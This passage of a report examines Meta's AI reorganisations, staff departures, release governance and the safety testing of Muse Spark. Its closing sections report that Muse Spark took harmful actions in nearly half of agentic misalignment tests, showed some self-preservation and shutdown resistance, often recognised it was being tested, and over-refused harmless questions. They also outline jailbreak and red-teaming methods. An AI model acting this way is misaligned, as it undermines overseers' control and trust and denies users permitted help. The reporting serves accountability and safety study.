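| AI Studio and features in Meta's apps | AI products team | Probably Products and Applied Research |
| Work with outside developers | Unclear | Products and Applied Research |
| Trust | Unclear | Products and Applied Research |
| Computing infrastructure for AI | Unclear | MSL Infra (Ramani, perhaps with Frenkel) |

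Meta also paused hiring across MSL except for critical jobs, which Wang's staff would consider each week. Andy Stone, the Meta spokesman, called both changes "mundane" and said the company was organising itself after bringing in new people. That is plausible, but Glover counts this as Meta's fourth overhaul of its AI teams in less than six months. Even if each change was sensible, they kept changing who was training the next model and when testing could begin, which a safety team needs to know.

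### Did the memos name a safety unit?

No safety unit appears among the main groups in any published account of the May, June and August memos. The evidence is strongest for June, because that memo's full text is public and doesn't contain the word "safety". Zuckerberg's descriptions of the eleven researchers cover reasoning, voice, image generation, pre-training, post-training and running models efficiently, but not safety. Some of the researchers had worked on post-training, though, which normally includes safety tuning.

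Wang's memo, as quoted by Field, placed the "Assistant, Voice, Media, Trust, Embodiment and Developer pillars" in Products and Applied Research. The Trust pillar was very likely the successor to Generative AI Trust and Safety, which some former Responsible AI staff had joined.

The memos show that safety wasn't one of the top-level groups in August 2025, and that none of the group heads reporting to Wang had safety as their main job. They also suggest that Zuckerberg didn't think it essential to mention safety when he explained the new division to his staff.

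They don't show that Meta had stopped doing safety work or closed the teams responsible for it. Zuckerberg's memo doesn't name an infrastructure team either, though Meta obviously had people running its computers. Leaders usually write such memos to tell staff who their new boss is and to build enthusiasm for the company's plans, so they may leave out a team whose work isn't changing. By April 2026 MSL had a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and that team or some of its members may have been there all along.

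MSL also tried to add security specialists. In June 2026 it was hiring three founders of Virtue AI, a startup that makes security tools for AI, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Less than four months later, a Meta spokesperson told Gold that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026).

Trust's place in the structure is more informative than the absence of the word "safety". The Llama 2 and Llama 3 teams had tuned their own models for safety, with former Responsible AI staff working beside them. The August structure put post-training in TBD Lab and Trust in Friedman's group. The two could still work closely, and Trust may have kept supplying examples and tests for training. Being near the products also had advantages, since some of Meta's worst failures had come from its chatbots' rules and features rather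 than the underlying model. But if Trust wanted TBD Lab to spend another month on safety tuning, the request would have to go through Friedman to Wang, who ran TBD Lab himself.

Cox's position had been somewhat similar, since he was responsible for both the products and the models, but he hadn't personally led the team that trained Llama. A disagreement between Trust and the people training the model would now go to an executive who led the training.

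### Another AI organisation, under Bosworth

Wang's structure soon changed again. In October 2025 MSL cut about 600 jobs, according to Fortune's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (2025). The following week Vishal Shah, who had led Meta's virtual-reality "metaverse" project for four years, moved to MSL to run AI products under Friedman, Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025) reports. Trust's exact reporting line isn't public, but if it became part of Shah's organisation, that put it one step further from Wang.

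In March 2026 Meta created an applied AI engineering organisation outside MSL. Its head, Maher Saba, came from Reality Labs, the headset division, and reports to the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth. Kahn quotes an internal memo that describes the organisation's job as working alongside Wang's division to build "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". This probably means collecting examples of the models' mistakes and of tasks people want done, and turning them into training data.

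Kahn reports that many people saw Zuckerberg as hedging. If Wang's long-term research took years to produce anything useful, Bosworth's engineers would still be improving AI for products. A harsher interpretation is that Zuckerberg was sidelining Wang by giving another executive part of the work on models, less than a year after hiring Wang to run all of it.

Later events mostly count against the harsher view. Wang's division released its first model, Muse Spark, the next month. In September, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) still described TBD Lab as the centre of Zuckerberg's AI strategy. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in late November Wang was still Meta's AI chief and was warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. A parallel product effort fits these events better, and Zuckerberg had done something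 similar before, when he let GenAI grow alongside FAIR. Another possible explanation is that Meta needed a lot of training data and Bosworth had engineers available to produce it.

In either case, Saba's organisation made it less clear who was responsible for a model's behaviour. If the data engine supplied examples that made a model less safe, Wang's staff would presumably have to deal with the result, but they had no authority over the people who had produced the examples. Only Zuckerberg was above both Wang and Bosworth.

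Bosworth was also involved in a project called "AI for work", which aimed to make AI agents central to Meta's own operations. In April 2026 Meta put Emily Dalton Smith in charge of combining and improving its internal AI tools, including Metamate, its employees' AI assistant. By June she was leaving and would work with Bosworth until someone took over, according to The Next Web's *Meta executive leading internal AI overhaul departs after two months*.

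Meta made much larger changes in May, when it laid off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Another 7,000 would get different roles as part of its shift towards AI, according to NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). The first figure comes from a company memo and the second from an unnamed person familiar with the plans. Together they imply that the changes affected nearly one in five employees. There seems to be no public count of how many of the 15,000 worked on safety, or how many of those with new roles joined MSL or Saba's organisation.

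By September Meta was reorganising again, this time in its Applied AI division, presumably the one Saba leads. The top-level structure at the end of 2026 is fairly clear. Wang runs MSL and reports to Zuckerberg, while Bosworth oversees a separate group of AI engineers. Who leads each group within MSL is less certain, because Meta doesn't seem to have published an updated list since Wang's August 2025 memo.

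### From Llama to Muse

Meta never explicitly announced the end of Llama. Zuckerberg promised further versions in June 2025, but Meta doesn't seem to have released Llama 4.1 or 4.2. By late August it had abandoned Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and Wang's team was building a new one from scratch, according to Chang and Wang, who cite The New York Times and Bloomberg. The team favoured keeping the new model closed, and Meta was also considering using other companies' models.

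Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* describes TBD Lab as overseeing Meta's large language models "including Llama". But the lab's purpose was to train something better than Llama, and the group meant to improve Llama no longer existed.

The result was Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026. Meta said it had spent nine months rebuilding its methods, including the model's design and the selection of training data, and could now match the ability of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. The rebuilding included the move to written principles in safety tuning.

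Muse Spark was Meta's first major language model since the original LLaMA that developers couldn't freely download. It ran Meta's own assistant, and only selected partners could connect their software to it. Kahn considered this access even more restrictive than that of rivals' paid models, which any developer could use. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

It has since released the weights of some of them. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta's engineers reduced the memory it needs from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, so it can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta made it by distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and published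 it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few restrictions. The much larger Muse Spark Open followed in October, under Meta's own licence with some commercial limits. Meta kept Muse Wonder, its strongest model, closed.

Meta has therefore replaced "open by default" with a decision for each model about whether to publish its weights, and so far it has not published those of its best model. This should make it easier for safety staff to argue against a release, because they no longer have to ask for an exception to the company's strategy.

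Safety may not have been the main reason for the change. Zuckerberg's case for giving Llama away was also largely commercial, but Meta is spending far more now than when he made it. It plans capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before. Wang recalled that at the end of 2025 Susan Li, the finance chief, took him aside several times to warn him that "this model has to work". A company spending this much has good commercial reasons not to give its best model to competitors. It also has strong reasons to release the model on time, and Li was putting that pressure on Wang, to whom everyone in MSL, including its safety staff, ultimately reported.

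## Who was cut, who left, and what did FAIR lose?

Meta cut about 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs in October 2025, and its research lab, FAIR, probably lost the most. FAIR's two best-known leaders, Joelle Pineau and Yann LeCun, left the same year, and Meta began to review the lab's research more closely before publication. Several researchers hired for the new division have also left. The loss to safety is hard to measure, because Meta doesn't seem to have published how many of these people worked on it.

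### The October 2025 cuts

Alexandr Wang announced the cuts in a memo on 22 October. Axios first reported them in *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025), which put the total at roughly 600 of several thousand roles. Meta confirmed the cuts the same day, according to ClickOrlando (2025). They affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab.

There is no public breakdown of the cuts by group. SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs* cites a New York Times report that most of them were in FAIR. *Départ de Yann LeCun, frustrations de la nouvelle équipe*, from the French newsletter parlonsfutur, quotes a press report that also mentions "deep cuts" there. If the division had 3,000 roles, it lost one in five, and FAIR presumably lost a larger share of its own.

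Meta cut 600 positions, but many of the people who held them may have stayed at the company. Wang expected most to find other jobs there. Particle.news' *Meta Cuts 600 Jobs in Superintelligence Lab to Speed Decisions* reports that affected staff got a faster hiring process and their own team of recruiters, and that staff in Europe, the Middle East and Africa would go through a consultation first. FAIR still lost any researcher who moved to another part of Meta, such as advertising.

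Wang argued that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would be "more load-bearing". According to Axios, Meta had concluded that its older AI groups were too bureaucratic, and Zuckerberg had worried for months that they weren't producing the breakthroughs he wanted. Saving money doesn't seem to have been the main aim. Wang wrote that the cuts didn't signal "any decrease in investment", and TBD Lab was still hiring, having just recruited Ananya Kumar from OpenAI and Andrew Tulloch from Thinking Machines Lab, a startup he had co-founded.

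Jiaxun Cui, a researcher who lost her job, compared the process to "Squid Game", a television series in which the losers of children's games die, according to Longport's *Meta layoffs follow-up*. Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR who was also laid off, apologised to Cui for writing a recommendation letter. Cui had joined to work on reinforcement learning but never did any, and was caught in "endless departmental restructuring" before being laid off a few months later. Two people's experiences can't represent those of all 600 who were laid off, but Cui's case suggests that the reorganisations had themselves caused some of the waste Wang wanted to remove.

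The cuts may also have reached people who had trained Llama. When Wang dissolved the Llama group in August, its staff moved to FAIR, products and infrastructure, and he cut jobs in all three two months later. Meta could therefore have lost some of its experience with Llama's safety tuning.

### Who left, and from which group?

News reports often group these departures together. For example, Fortune's (2025) report on LeCun's plans to leave mentions the October cuts alongside the loss of the researchers who wrote the first Llama paper, some of whom had left to found Mistral more than two years earlier. The table lists the main departures since then separately.

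| Group | Person | Role | Left | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR | Joelle Pineau | Head of the lab | May 2025 | Chief AI officer at Cohere |
| FAIR | Yuandong Tian | Research director | October 2025, in the cuts | Not known at the time |
| FAIR | Yann LeCun | Chief scientist | End of 2025 | Founded AMI Labs |
| GenAI and its successors | Chaya Nayak | Led generative AI work | August 2025 | OpenAI |
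| GenAI and its successors | Ahmad Al-Dahle | Head of GenAI, then joint head of the Llama group | By January 2026 | Chief technology officer at Airbnb |
| Infrastructure | Bert Maher | Worked on PyTorch and Triton, software for building AI | Summer 2025 | Anthropic |
| Infrastructure | Tony Liu | Managed teams working on chips for training | Summer 2025 | Not given |
| MSL, outside TBD Lab | Avi Verma | Researcher | August 2025 | OpenAI |
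| MSL, outside TBD Lab | Rishabh Agarwal | Researcher | August 2025 | Not given |
| TBD Lab | Ethan Knight | Researcher | August 2025 | OpenAI |
| TBD Lab | Jiahui Yu | Led work on images, video and other media | Announced August 2026 | Starting a company |
| TBD Lab | Andrew Tulloch | Researcher | Announced September 2026 | Not given |

Pineau announced her departure in April 2025, saying only that she was leaving for a new opportunity, according to AIChief's *Meta Recruits Former DeepMind Director Robert Fergus to Head FAIR*. Llama 4 came out a few days later, so its poor reception can't have been the reason.

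LeCun has been far more open about his disagreement with Meta. He thinks language models can't lead to superintelligence, and he wants to build world models, systems that learn how the physical world works and predict the results of actions. He has said this may take about a decade, Fortune reports. According to Longterm Wiki, his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, sought funding at a valuation of about $3.5 billion and hired Alex LeBrun, co-founder of the medical AI company Nabla, as chief executive.

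But LeCun had held these views for years while working at Meta, so they don't explain why he left in 2025. That year Wang, who is more than 35 years younger, had become his boss. According to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), LeCun told the Financial Times that Wang "learns fast" but has "no experience with research", and called the division's approach a dead end. The press report in parlonsfutur also attributes his departure partly to frustration over resources. He disliked the new publication rules too. He probably left because he could no longer pursue his ideas at Meta on terms he accepted.

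Al-Dahle's departure is easier to understand, because Wang's August reorganisation had left him without a team. Airbnb announced his new job five months later. Nayak left after nearly a decade at Meta, and her reasons aren't public. Meta lost two people who knew how GenAI had worked, though neither departure was a loss to TBD Lab.

### How serious were the early exits?

The new division began losing people almost immediately. Morris (2025), in *Turnover Hits Meta's New AI Division as Early Hires Exit*, counts at least eight departures in less than two months. Meta replied that some turnover is normal in an organisation of this size. This is reasonable, because eight departures in two months from a staff of 3,000 would be an annual rate of less than 2%. However, these were only the departures that journalists had noticed, and some of the people who left were senior. Maher had been at Meta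 for twelve years and Liu for more than eight.

Former staff complained of shifting goals and unclear communication, and Morris reports that very large pay offers to newcomers had caused resentment among existing employees.

Meta told The Verge that only Knight had belonged to TBD Lab, while Verma and Agarwal were in the wider division. That distinction bears on who was training the next model, although The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) dismisses it as hair-splitting. Agarwal wasn't quite a new recruit, since he had joined Meta in April, before the division existed. The Decoder says Verma stayed for less than a month, but Morris says he reportedly withdrew before his first day.

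Meta may have nearly lost Shengjia Zhao, which would have been a much bigger loss. Four people told the Financial Times that he had threatened to return to OpenAI, and had signed the paperwork, before Meta made him chief scientist. The Decoder points out that this could be true even if he had led the lab's science from the start, as Meta insists.

The 2026 departures are harder to dismiss as early instability. Yu was one of the eleven recruits named in Zuckerberg's founding memo. 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026) says he helped set up TBD Lab and his team worked on Muse Spark and Meta's image and video models. He left to work on something he considered vital to humanity's future and badly neglected, but did not say what it was. Ruoming Pang, another senior recruit, had already left.

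Tulloch had worked at Meta for eleven years before leaving for OpenAI in 2023. In 2025 he turned down a Meta package that could have been worth $1.5 billion, then rejoined the company a few months later for an undisclosed amount. These details come from The Wall Street Journal, which 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) summarises in Chinese. According to Albergotti, Tulloch delayed his departure until Meta had launched its Muse assistant and models, which suggests that he wasn't trying to disrupt the release. He didn't tell colleagues where he was going next, and Meta declined to comment.

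Neither Yu nor Tulloch seems to have publicly given a dispute over safety as a reason for leaving. By contrast, a researcher resigned from Anthropic in the same week as Tulloch's announcement out of fear that AI companies were racing to build something they might not be able to control.

Meta could still attract replacements, so the departures don't show that TBD Lab was short of talent. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, joined the division in August 2026. But some of the lab's senior people stayed for only about a year, which makes it harder to build up experience of how earlier models failed.

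### What changed in FAIR's work?

Rob Fergus took over from Pineau in May 2025. He had helped LeCun start FAIR and then spent several years at Google DeepMind. According to ETCentric, Fergus was running the lab's operations in August while LeCun led its long-term research. Meta doesn't seem to have named anyone to take over LeCun's role after he left.

FAIR's purpose was also changing. Its researchers had previously succeeded by publishing work that other scientists found useful. After Wang's August memo, their work also had to contribute to Meta's next model, preferably without helping other companies build theirs.

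That autumn Meta added an extra review before FAIR could publish its work. The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* attributes this to two people familiar with the matter, and six people said some researchers saw it as a restriction on their freedom. Meta had been pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. Two people said the changes bothered LeCun so much that he wondered aloud in September whether to resign as chief scientist.

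The review policy isn't public, so it is unclear who reviewed papers or how often they blocked one. An additional review could improve safety if it stopped researchers from publishing a dangerous method. But the reported motive was commercial, and a reviewer protecting Meta's commercial interests might also hold back a paper that exposed a weakness in Meta's models.

FAIR's condition in late 2026 mostly has to be inferred, because Meta doesn't seem to have published the lab's size since the cuts or confirmed that Fergus still leads it. Some of FAIR's best-known work is certainly still in use. In July 2026, Meta's *Reimagining Independence* promoted the University of Pittsburgh's use of SAM and DINO, two families of open vision models that began at FAIR, in robots that assist disabled people. SAM picks out objects in images, and DINO learns to recognise visual features without human labels.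 The post is good evidence that Meta still values this work, but it shows little about how much new long-term research the lab can do.

### Small teams or independent research?

There is a reasonable case for Wang's smaller teams. The first LLaMA paper had 14 authors, while hundreds of people contributed to Llama 3. A small group can agree on a design quickly and doesn't have to spend months negotiating with other departments for chips. Muse Spark, which came out less than six months after the cuts, is some evidence that this worked. Meta was also under pressure to show results. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's market value had fallen by more than $240 billion after Zuckerberg revealed plans to spend over $100 billion on AI in 2026.

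But the team that built the first LLaMA could use methods and software from many other researchers in its lab. TBD Lab could draw on thousands of people elsewhere in Meta and hire from competitors at great expense. TBD Lab's success doesn't show that the whole division needed fewer people.

According to Reuters, Meta's leaders later decided to shrink teams by 60% because of AI, before Zuckerberg changed his mind. Klaric (2026) argues in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* that the episode left the company with low morale and a mercenary culture. More than 1,600 employees also signed a petition against a programme that recorded their clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents, according to The Straits Times. Meta suspended the programme in June 2026 after a data security problem.

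The argument for independent research is that nobody can tell which ideas a company will need in ten years. A product team will rationally neglect work that can't help its next release, even if that work could matter much more later. FAIR's critics could reply that Meta had funded the lab generously for more than a decade and still fallen behind on language models. But FAIR had produced the model that made Llama possible, so this is a fair criticism of how Meta turned research into products and a weak argument against long-term research.

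LeCun's work on world models can continue at AMI Labs. If it succeeds there, the public may benefit just as much as if he had stayed at Meta, but Meta will have less of the expertise.

### What did this cost safety?

FAIR's researchers developed methods that helped make the later Llama models safer, though FAIR wasn't responsible for those models' safety. One was Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024. It uses a language model to keep rewriting attacks on another model, and saves the most effective attack for each combination of subject and technique. This produces a varied set of attacks, whereas a simpler program might keep finding the same weakness. The Llama 3 team used the method to create data for safety tuning.

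Tian, who lost his job in the October cuts, co-wrote AdvPrompter, also from 2024. He and his colleagues trained a language model to add ordinary-looking text to a harmful request until the target model complied. Training the target on these attacks then made it harder to fool. Other FAIR researchers worked with the University of California, Berkeley to train Meta SecAlign, an open model from 2025, to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents. FAIR also developed invisible watermarks for identifying AI-generated images.

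Meta doesn't seem to have said which of these projects continued after the cuts. It lost one of AdvPrompter's authors with Tian's departure, but the published method is still available to anyone. It is unclear whether the SecAlign and watermarking teams lost people.

With Pineau, FAIR also lost someone who had campaigned for years to make machine-learning research reproducible, including through a checklist that a major conference asked authors to complete. Reproducibility matters for safety claims, which outsiders often can't check. Fergus co-wrote the 2013 paper that drew attention to adversarial examples, tiny changes to an image that make a neural network misidentify it, so at least in 2025 FAIR still had a leader who understood how models can fail.

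The cuts probably affected some kinds of safety work more than others. Wang spared TBD Lab, which handled post-training. The product group lost jobs, though the Trust teams within it may not have. Meta could still tune and test its newest models, but work on problems that might appear several models later was more exposed to the cuts.

Wang's case for fewer conversations also has a particular drawback for safety. One of the conversations lost may be with a tester who wants another week, or with a researcher in a different group who has noticed a fault, even if many conversations in a large company are a waste of time. FAIR's researchers were well placed to raise such problems because their careers didn't depend on the next launch. After 2025 there were fewer of them, they had to get more of their work approved before publishing it, and their lab reported to the executive who was training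 the models.

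## Who decides on a release inside Meta Superintelligence Labs?

Under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Meta published in April 2026, Alexandr Wang makes the final decision on releasing the company's most advanced models. As Chief AI Officer, he also runs the lab that trains them. A Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him, organises the testing and helps him rate each model's danger. Muse Spark seems to have been the first model to go through this process. Meta rated it high-risk for chemical and biological weapons, added safeguards, and then released it.

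### The people who test the models

MSL's Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team and the AI Security Team wrote Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The first team's name refers to measuring dangerous abilities, attacking the model, and checking whether it behaves as its makers intended. Meta doesn't seem to have published the size of either team.

The report lists Summer Yue as its contact without a job title, so it doesn't establish whether she was the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta's July report on Muse Spark 1.1 lists a different contact. There seems to be no public explanation for the change, and companies change report contacts for many ordinary reasons.

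In June 2026 Meta hired the three Virtue AI founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and part of their team to strengthen the security of its AI agents. According to an internal post cited by Axios, Li and Song would report to Nat Friedman, who runs MSL's product group, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. None would report to the Director of Alignment and Risk, so Meta probably hired them more to improve its products and research than to improve its release decisions.

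By 2 October Meta was letting the Virtue staff go. Meta spokesman Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and told Gold that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. Ten days later Meta released Muse Wonder. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) describes it as built to run personal and professional agents. Virtue's founders had come to Meta to secure systems of this kind, though no public evidence suggests that their departure affected Muse Wonder's tests.

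### How a model gets approved

The 2026 framework keeps the three stages of the 2025 version, but Meta now assigns the main decisions to particular posts. The process works like this:

1. Staff predict what a planned model will be able to do, choose comparable models and consider how Meta would deploy it.
2. Testers measure its dangerous abilities, usually before Meta has added any safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then rate it as critical, high, or moderate or lower.
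3. If the rating is high or critical, Meta adds safeguards and attacks them to see whether they hold.
4. Staff assess the residual risk. The research or product teams review this assessment, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed.
5. The Chief AI Officer or the Director asks for more testing, asks for more safeguards or approves the model.
6. Meta publishes a preparedness report with the test results and the reasons for its decision.

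Meta also withholds certain safety tests from the training teams so that they can't tune the model to pass them. The Llama 3 paper described no such separation for its safety tests.

The framework is ambiguous about who can approve a release. Its description of the final decision says the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director can approve a model, but its section on accountability says deployment goes ahead "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". The most natural reading of the two passages together is that either person can send a model back for more work, but only Wang, as Chief AI Officer, can release it. Wang may also be able to delegate some approvals to the Director. Either way, a release would be unlikely to go ahead against his wishes.

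It is less clear whether the Director could stop a release that Wang wanted. The two rate the model together, so the Director could refuse to agree to a lower rating, but Meta gives no rule for settling a dispute between them. Wang supervises the Director, so he could presumably overrule the objection.

The Director could then appeal to an internal governance team, which periodically reviews Meta's risk management, or to the board of directors, which oversees compliance. The framework doesn't require either to approve individual models. The company-wide launch review must establish that risks are sufficiently mitigated, but it covers every kind of Meta product, and its staff may not be able to challenge MSL's experts on biology.

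Meta was also developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework confidentially, with protection from retaliation. All reports would eventually reach the governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, so Wang would see a complaint that he had approved a dangerous model. Anonymity would help, but a detailed complaint about a particular test could still reveal who made it if only a few people knew enough to do so.

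### Which rules became stricter?

The table compares the new framework with version 1.1, from February 2025. The last column is a judgement, since Meta's own list doesn't classify the changes this way.

| Subject | Version 1.1 | Version 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Clearer responsibility, possibly fewer people |
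| Critical risk | The model uniquely enables a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate this | The same, or continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario | Stricter |
| High risk | The model gives significant uplift | The model could substantially contribute to a scenario | Similar |
| Response to critical risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations | Looser |
| Response to high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Looser wording, similar in practice |
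| Access to a dangerous model | A few experts, or a core research team | Heightened access controls | Looser |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control | Stricter |
| Cyberattack on an organisation | The target follows best security practices | The target has typical security for its kind | Stricter |
| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models | Those likely to exceed Meta's earlier models in a risk area, or trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, among others | Stricter |
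| Publication | No promise to publish risk assessments | A preparedness report for each frontier release | Stricter |

The old "do not release" rule already allowed a release once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, so the move to "deploy with mitigations" is a smaller change than it sounds. The change at the critical level is more serious. Meta used to stop development by default, but now development can continue if safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The old framework also had ways to avoid a permanent stop, but they began with a pause.

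On the other hand, more models could now count as critical. Meta defines a model that "substantially contributes" to an outcome as a material factor in it, and one that "uniquely enables" an outcome as an essential controlling factor. Suppose a model under development could help a novice fix the laboratory step at which most attempts to make a pathogen fail. The model would be a material factor but not an essential one, because a hired expert could also have fixed that step. If an attacker could realistically steal the unfinished model and use it this way, the new framework could class it as critical before anyone proposed releasing it.

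The cyberattack rule also covers more realistic disasters than before. The 2025 scenario involved a well-defended network, so it wouldn't have covered a hospital with outdated software, though such security may be typical for a hospital. The wider definition of a frontier model would probably have covered Llama 4 Maverick too, because Meta presumably expected it to be more capable than Llama 3 in at least one risk area.

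Meta has added some numerical thresholds, which version 1.1 did not include. For example, before Meta releases a model rated high for biological risk, the model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests on BioTIER, a test about information that could support biological weapons. The minimum drops to 40% under typical attacks meant to get past the model's safeguards.

The 40% figure isn't very demanding. If an attack fails 40% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who tries it three times on the same question has about a 94% chance of getting an unsafe answer. Meta can raise the limit for more capable models, and monitoring may catch people who keep trying. But Meta calls the numbers illustrative. The Director and the Chief AI Officer apply them and also confirm any changes to the framework, so they could loosen a limit that a new model was about to fail, although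 Meta would have to publish a justification.

### How Muse Spark went from high risk to moderate

Meta dates the new framework to 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark, so most of the testing must have taken place while the company was still finishing the rules. Meta announced both the framework and the safety report on launch day, but the published version of the report is dated 28 April. Meta had promised only to publish reports "in a timely manner", and an earlier version may have been available. If not, people used Muse Spark for nearly three weeks before outsiders could read the full evidence for releasing it.

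According to Meta, Wang and the Director made the key decisions on the risk ratings. They coordinated regularly with legal, policy, risk and compliance staff, and the review ended with a "sign-off" on the ratings. It is unclear whether any of those departments could have refused. Meta had already given early versions of the model to a small percentage of its users, after running preliminary tests and turning on protections against chemical and biological misuse.

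**Chemical and biological weapons.** Without safeguards, Muse Spark substantially outperformed Meta's human experts on knowledge of biology and laboratory troubleshooting. Testers also found direct evidence that it could help someone acquire, produce or release a harmful agent. On tests of the main obstacles facing an attacker, it scored 66.7 for chemical threats, 50.0 for biological threats and 92.0 for carrying out an operation. Meta rated the model high risk because it couldn't rule out a substantial contribution to a catastrophe. This was a cautious rating, since the evidence didn't show that the model would make such a contribution.

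An unnamed open-weight model scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0 on the same tests. Meta's 2025 definition of uplift seemed to allow it to argue that Muse Spark added little to what attackers already had, but Meta didn't use this argument to avoid the high rating. The new framework's definition of uplift studies still lets the comparison group use existing AI models, so Meta could make the argument about a later model.

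Meta then trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to block them, deter persistent misuse and watch for suspicious patterns over time. With these safeguards, the model refused or safely answered 98.0% of BioTIER requests, well above the 80% minimum. Meta lowered the remaining risk to moderate and approved the release. It withheld some details of the safeguards to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but means outsiders can't check them all. Meta also put off a full assessment of whether the model could help well-resourced groups develop new biological weapons, because outside developers couldn't yet connect their own software to it.

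Meta's cybersecurity rules start with simple hacking challenges. If a model solves at least 75% of any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it high and can't deploy it in that way until testers have tried harder challenges. With ten attempts, a model that solves a challenge 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once.

On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Muse Spark succeeded 65.4% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark solved none of the more realistic scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Meta rated the risk as moderate or lower mainly because Muse Spark wasn't good enough at hacking, which could change with the next model, and partly because it usually refused to help.

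**Loss of control.** Muse Spark was poor at pursuing a hidden goal while doing another task, which made it less likely to get around monitoring. It also couldn't work independently on AI research for long enough to make the field advance faster than Meta could test new models. But it took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases on the Agentic Misalignment test. In controlled settings of this sort, Meta's testers saw some tendency to preserve itself and resist being shut down.

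The framework's example limit for this test is 50%, so Muse Spark passed narrowly. Meta published the limit on the day it launched the model, by which time it had presumably seen the result. There is no evidence that Meta chose the limit to suit Muse Spark, and the overall rating also depended on the model's limited abilities. Still, 50% is a generous limit, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

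### Where Muse Spark was strong and weak

The table shows some of the other safety results, with the 47.7% figure for comparison. All the numbers are percentages.

| Test | Better result | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies on biological weapons (BioTIER) | Higher | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| Successful attempts to get help with hacking | Lower | 9.0 | 59.0 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
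| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | Higher | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
| Successful jailbreaks over several messages | Lower | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| Harmful tasks completed as an agent (AgentHarm) | Lower | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| Successful prompt injections (AgentDojo) | Lower | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Harmful actions (Agentic Misalignment) | Lower | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

Muse Spark was best at refusing the most dangerous requests, where Meta had concentrated its safeguards. But the BioTIER comparison may overstate its advantage, because Meta tested Muse Spark with the protections it has in the Meta AI assistant and tested competitors through their developer interfaces, which leave out any extra protections in their own apps.

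Its weaknesses showed mostly when it worked as an agent. Meta argued that these didn't matter much yet, because most of the attacks depended on outside tools that users couldn't connect to Meta AI. That was a fair reason to release the April version, but it wouldn't justify giving a later version such tools. An outside team of human testers also found a handful of working jailbreaks. Meta fixed most of them before launch, so it released the assistant with at least one unfixed.

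The safeguards made the assistant more likely to refuse harmless requests. Muse Spark by itself refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions, while Meta AI refused 30.3% in its default mode and 17.6% in its slower "thinking" mode. A student trying to understand a common attack might find these refusals as annoying as Llama 2's.

For ordinary content safety, Meta tested Meta AI against its content policies in many languages, compared it with competing systems and found that it met internal standards, but it didn't publish the results or the standards. The report has much more detail on whether Meta AI would help with a nerve agent than on how it would treat a lonely 13-year-old. The lack of published results and standards is disappointing, because some of Meta's worst failures had come from chatbots' conversations with children.

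### What if the model knows it is in a test?

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, found that Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could pass and then act differently with real users.

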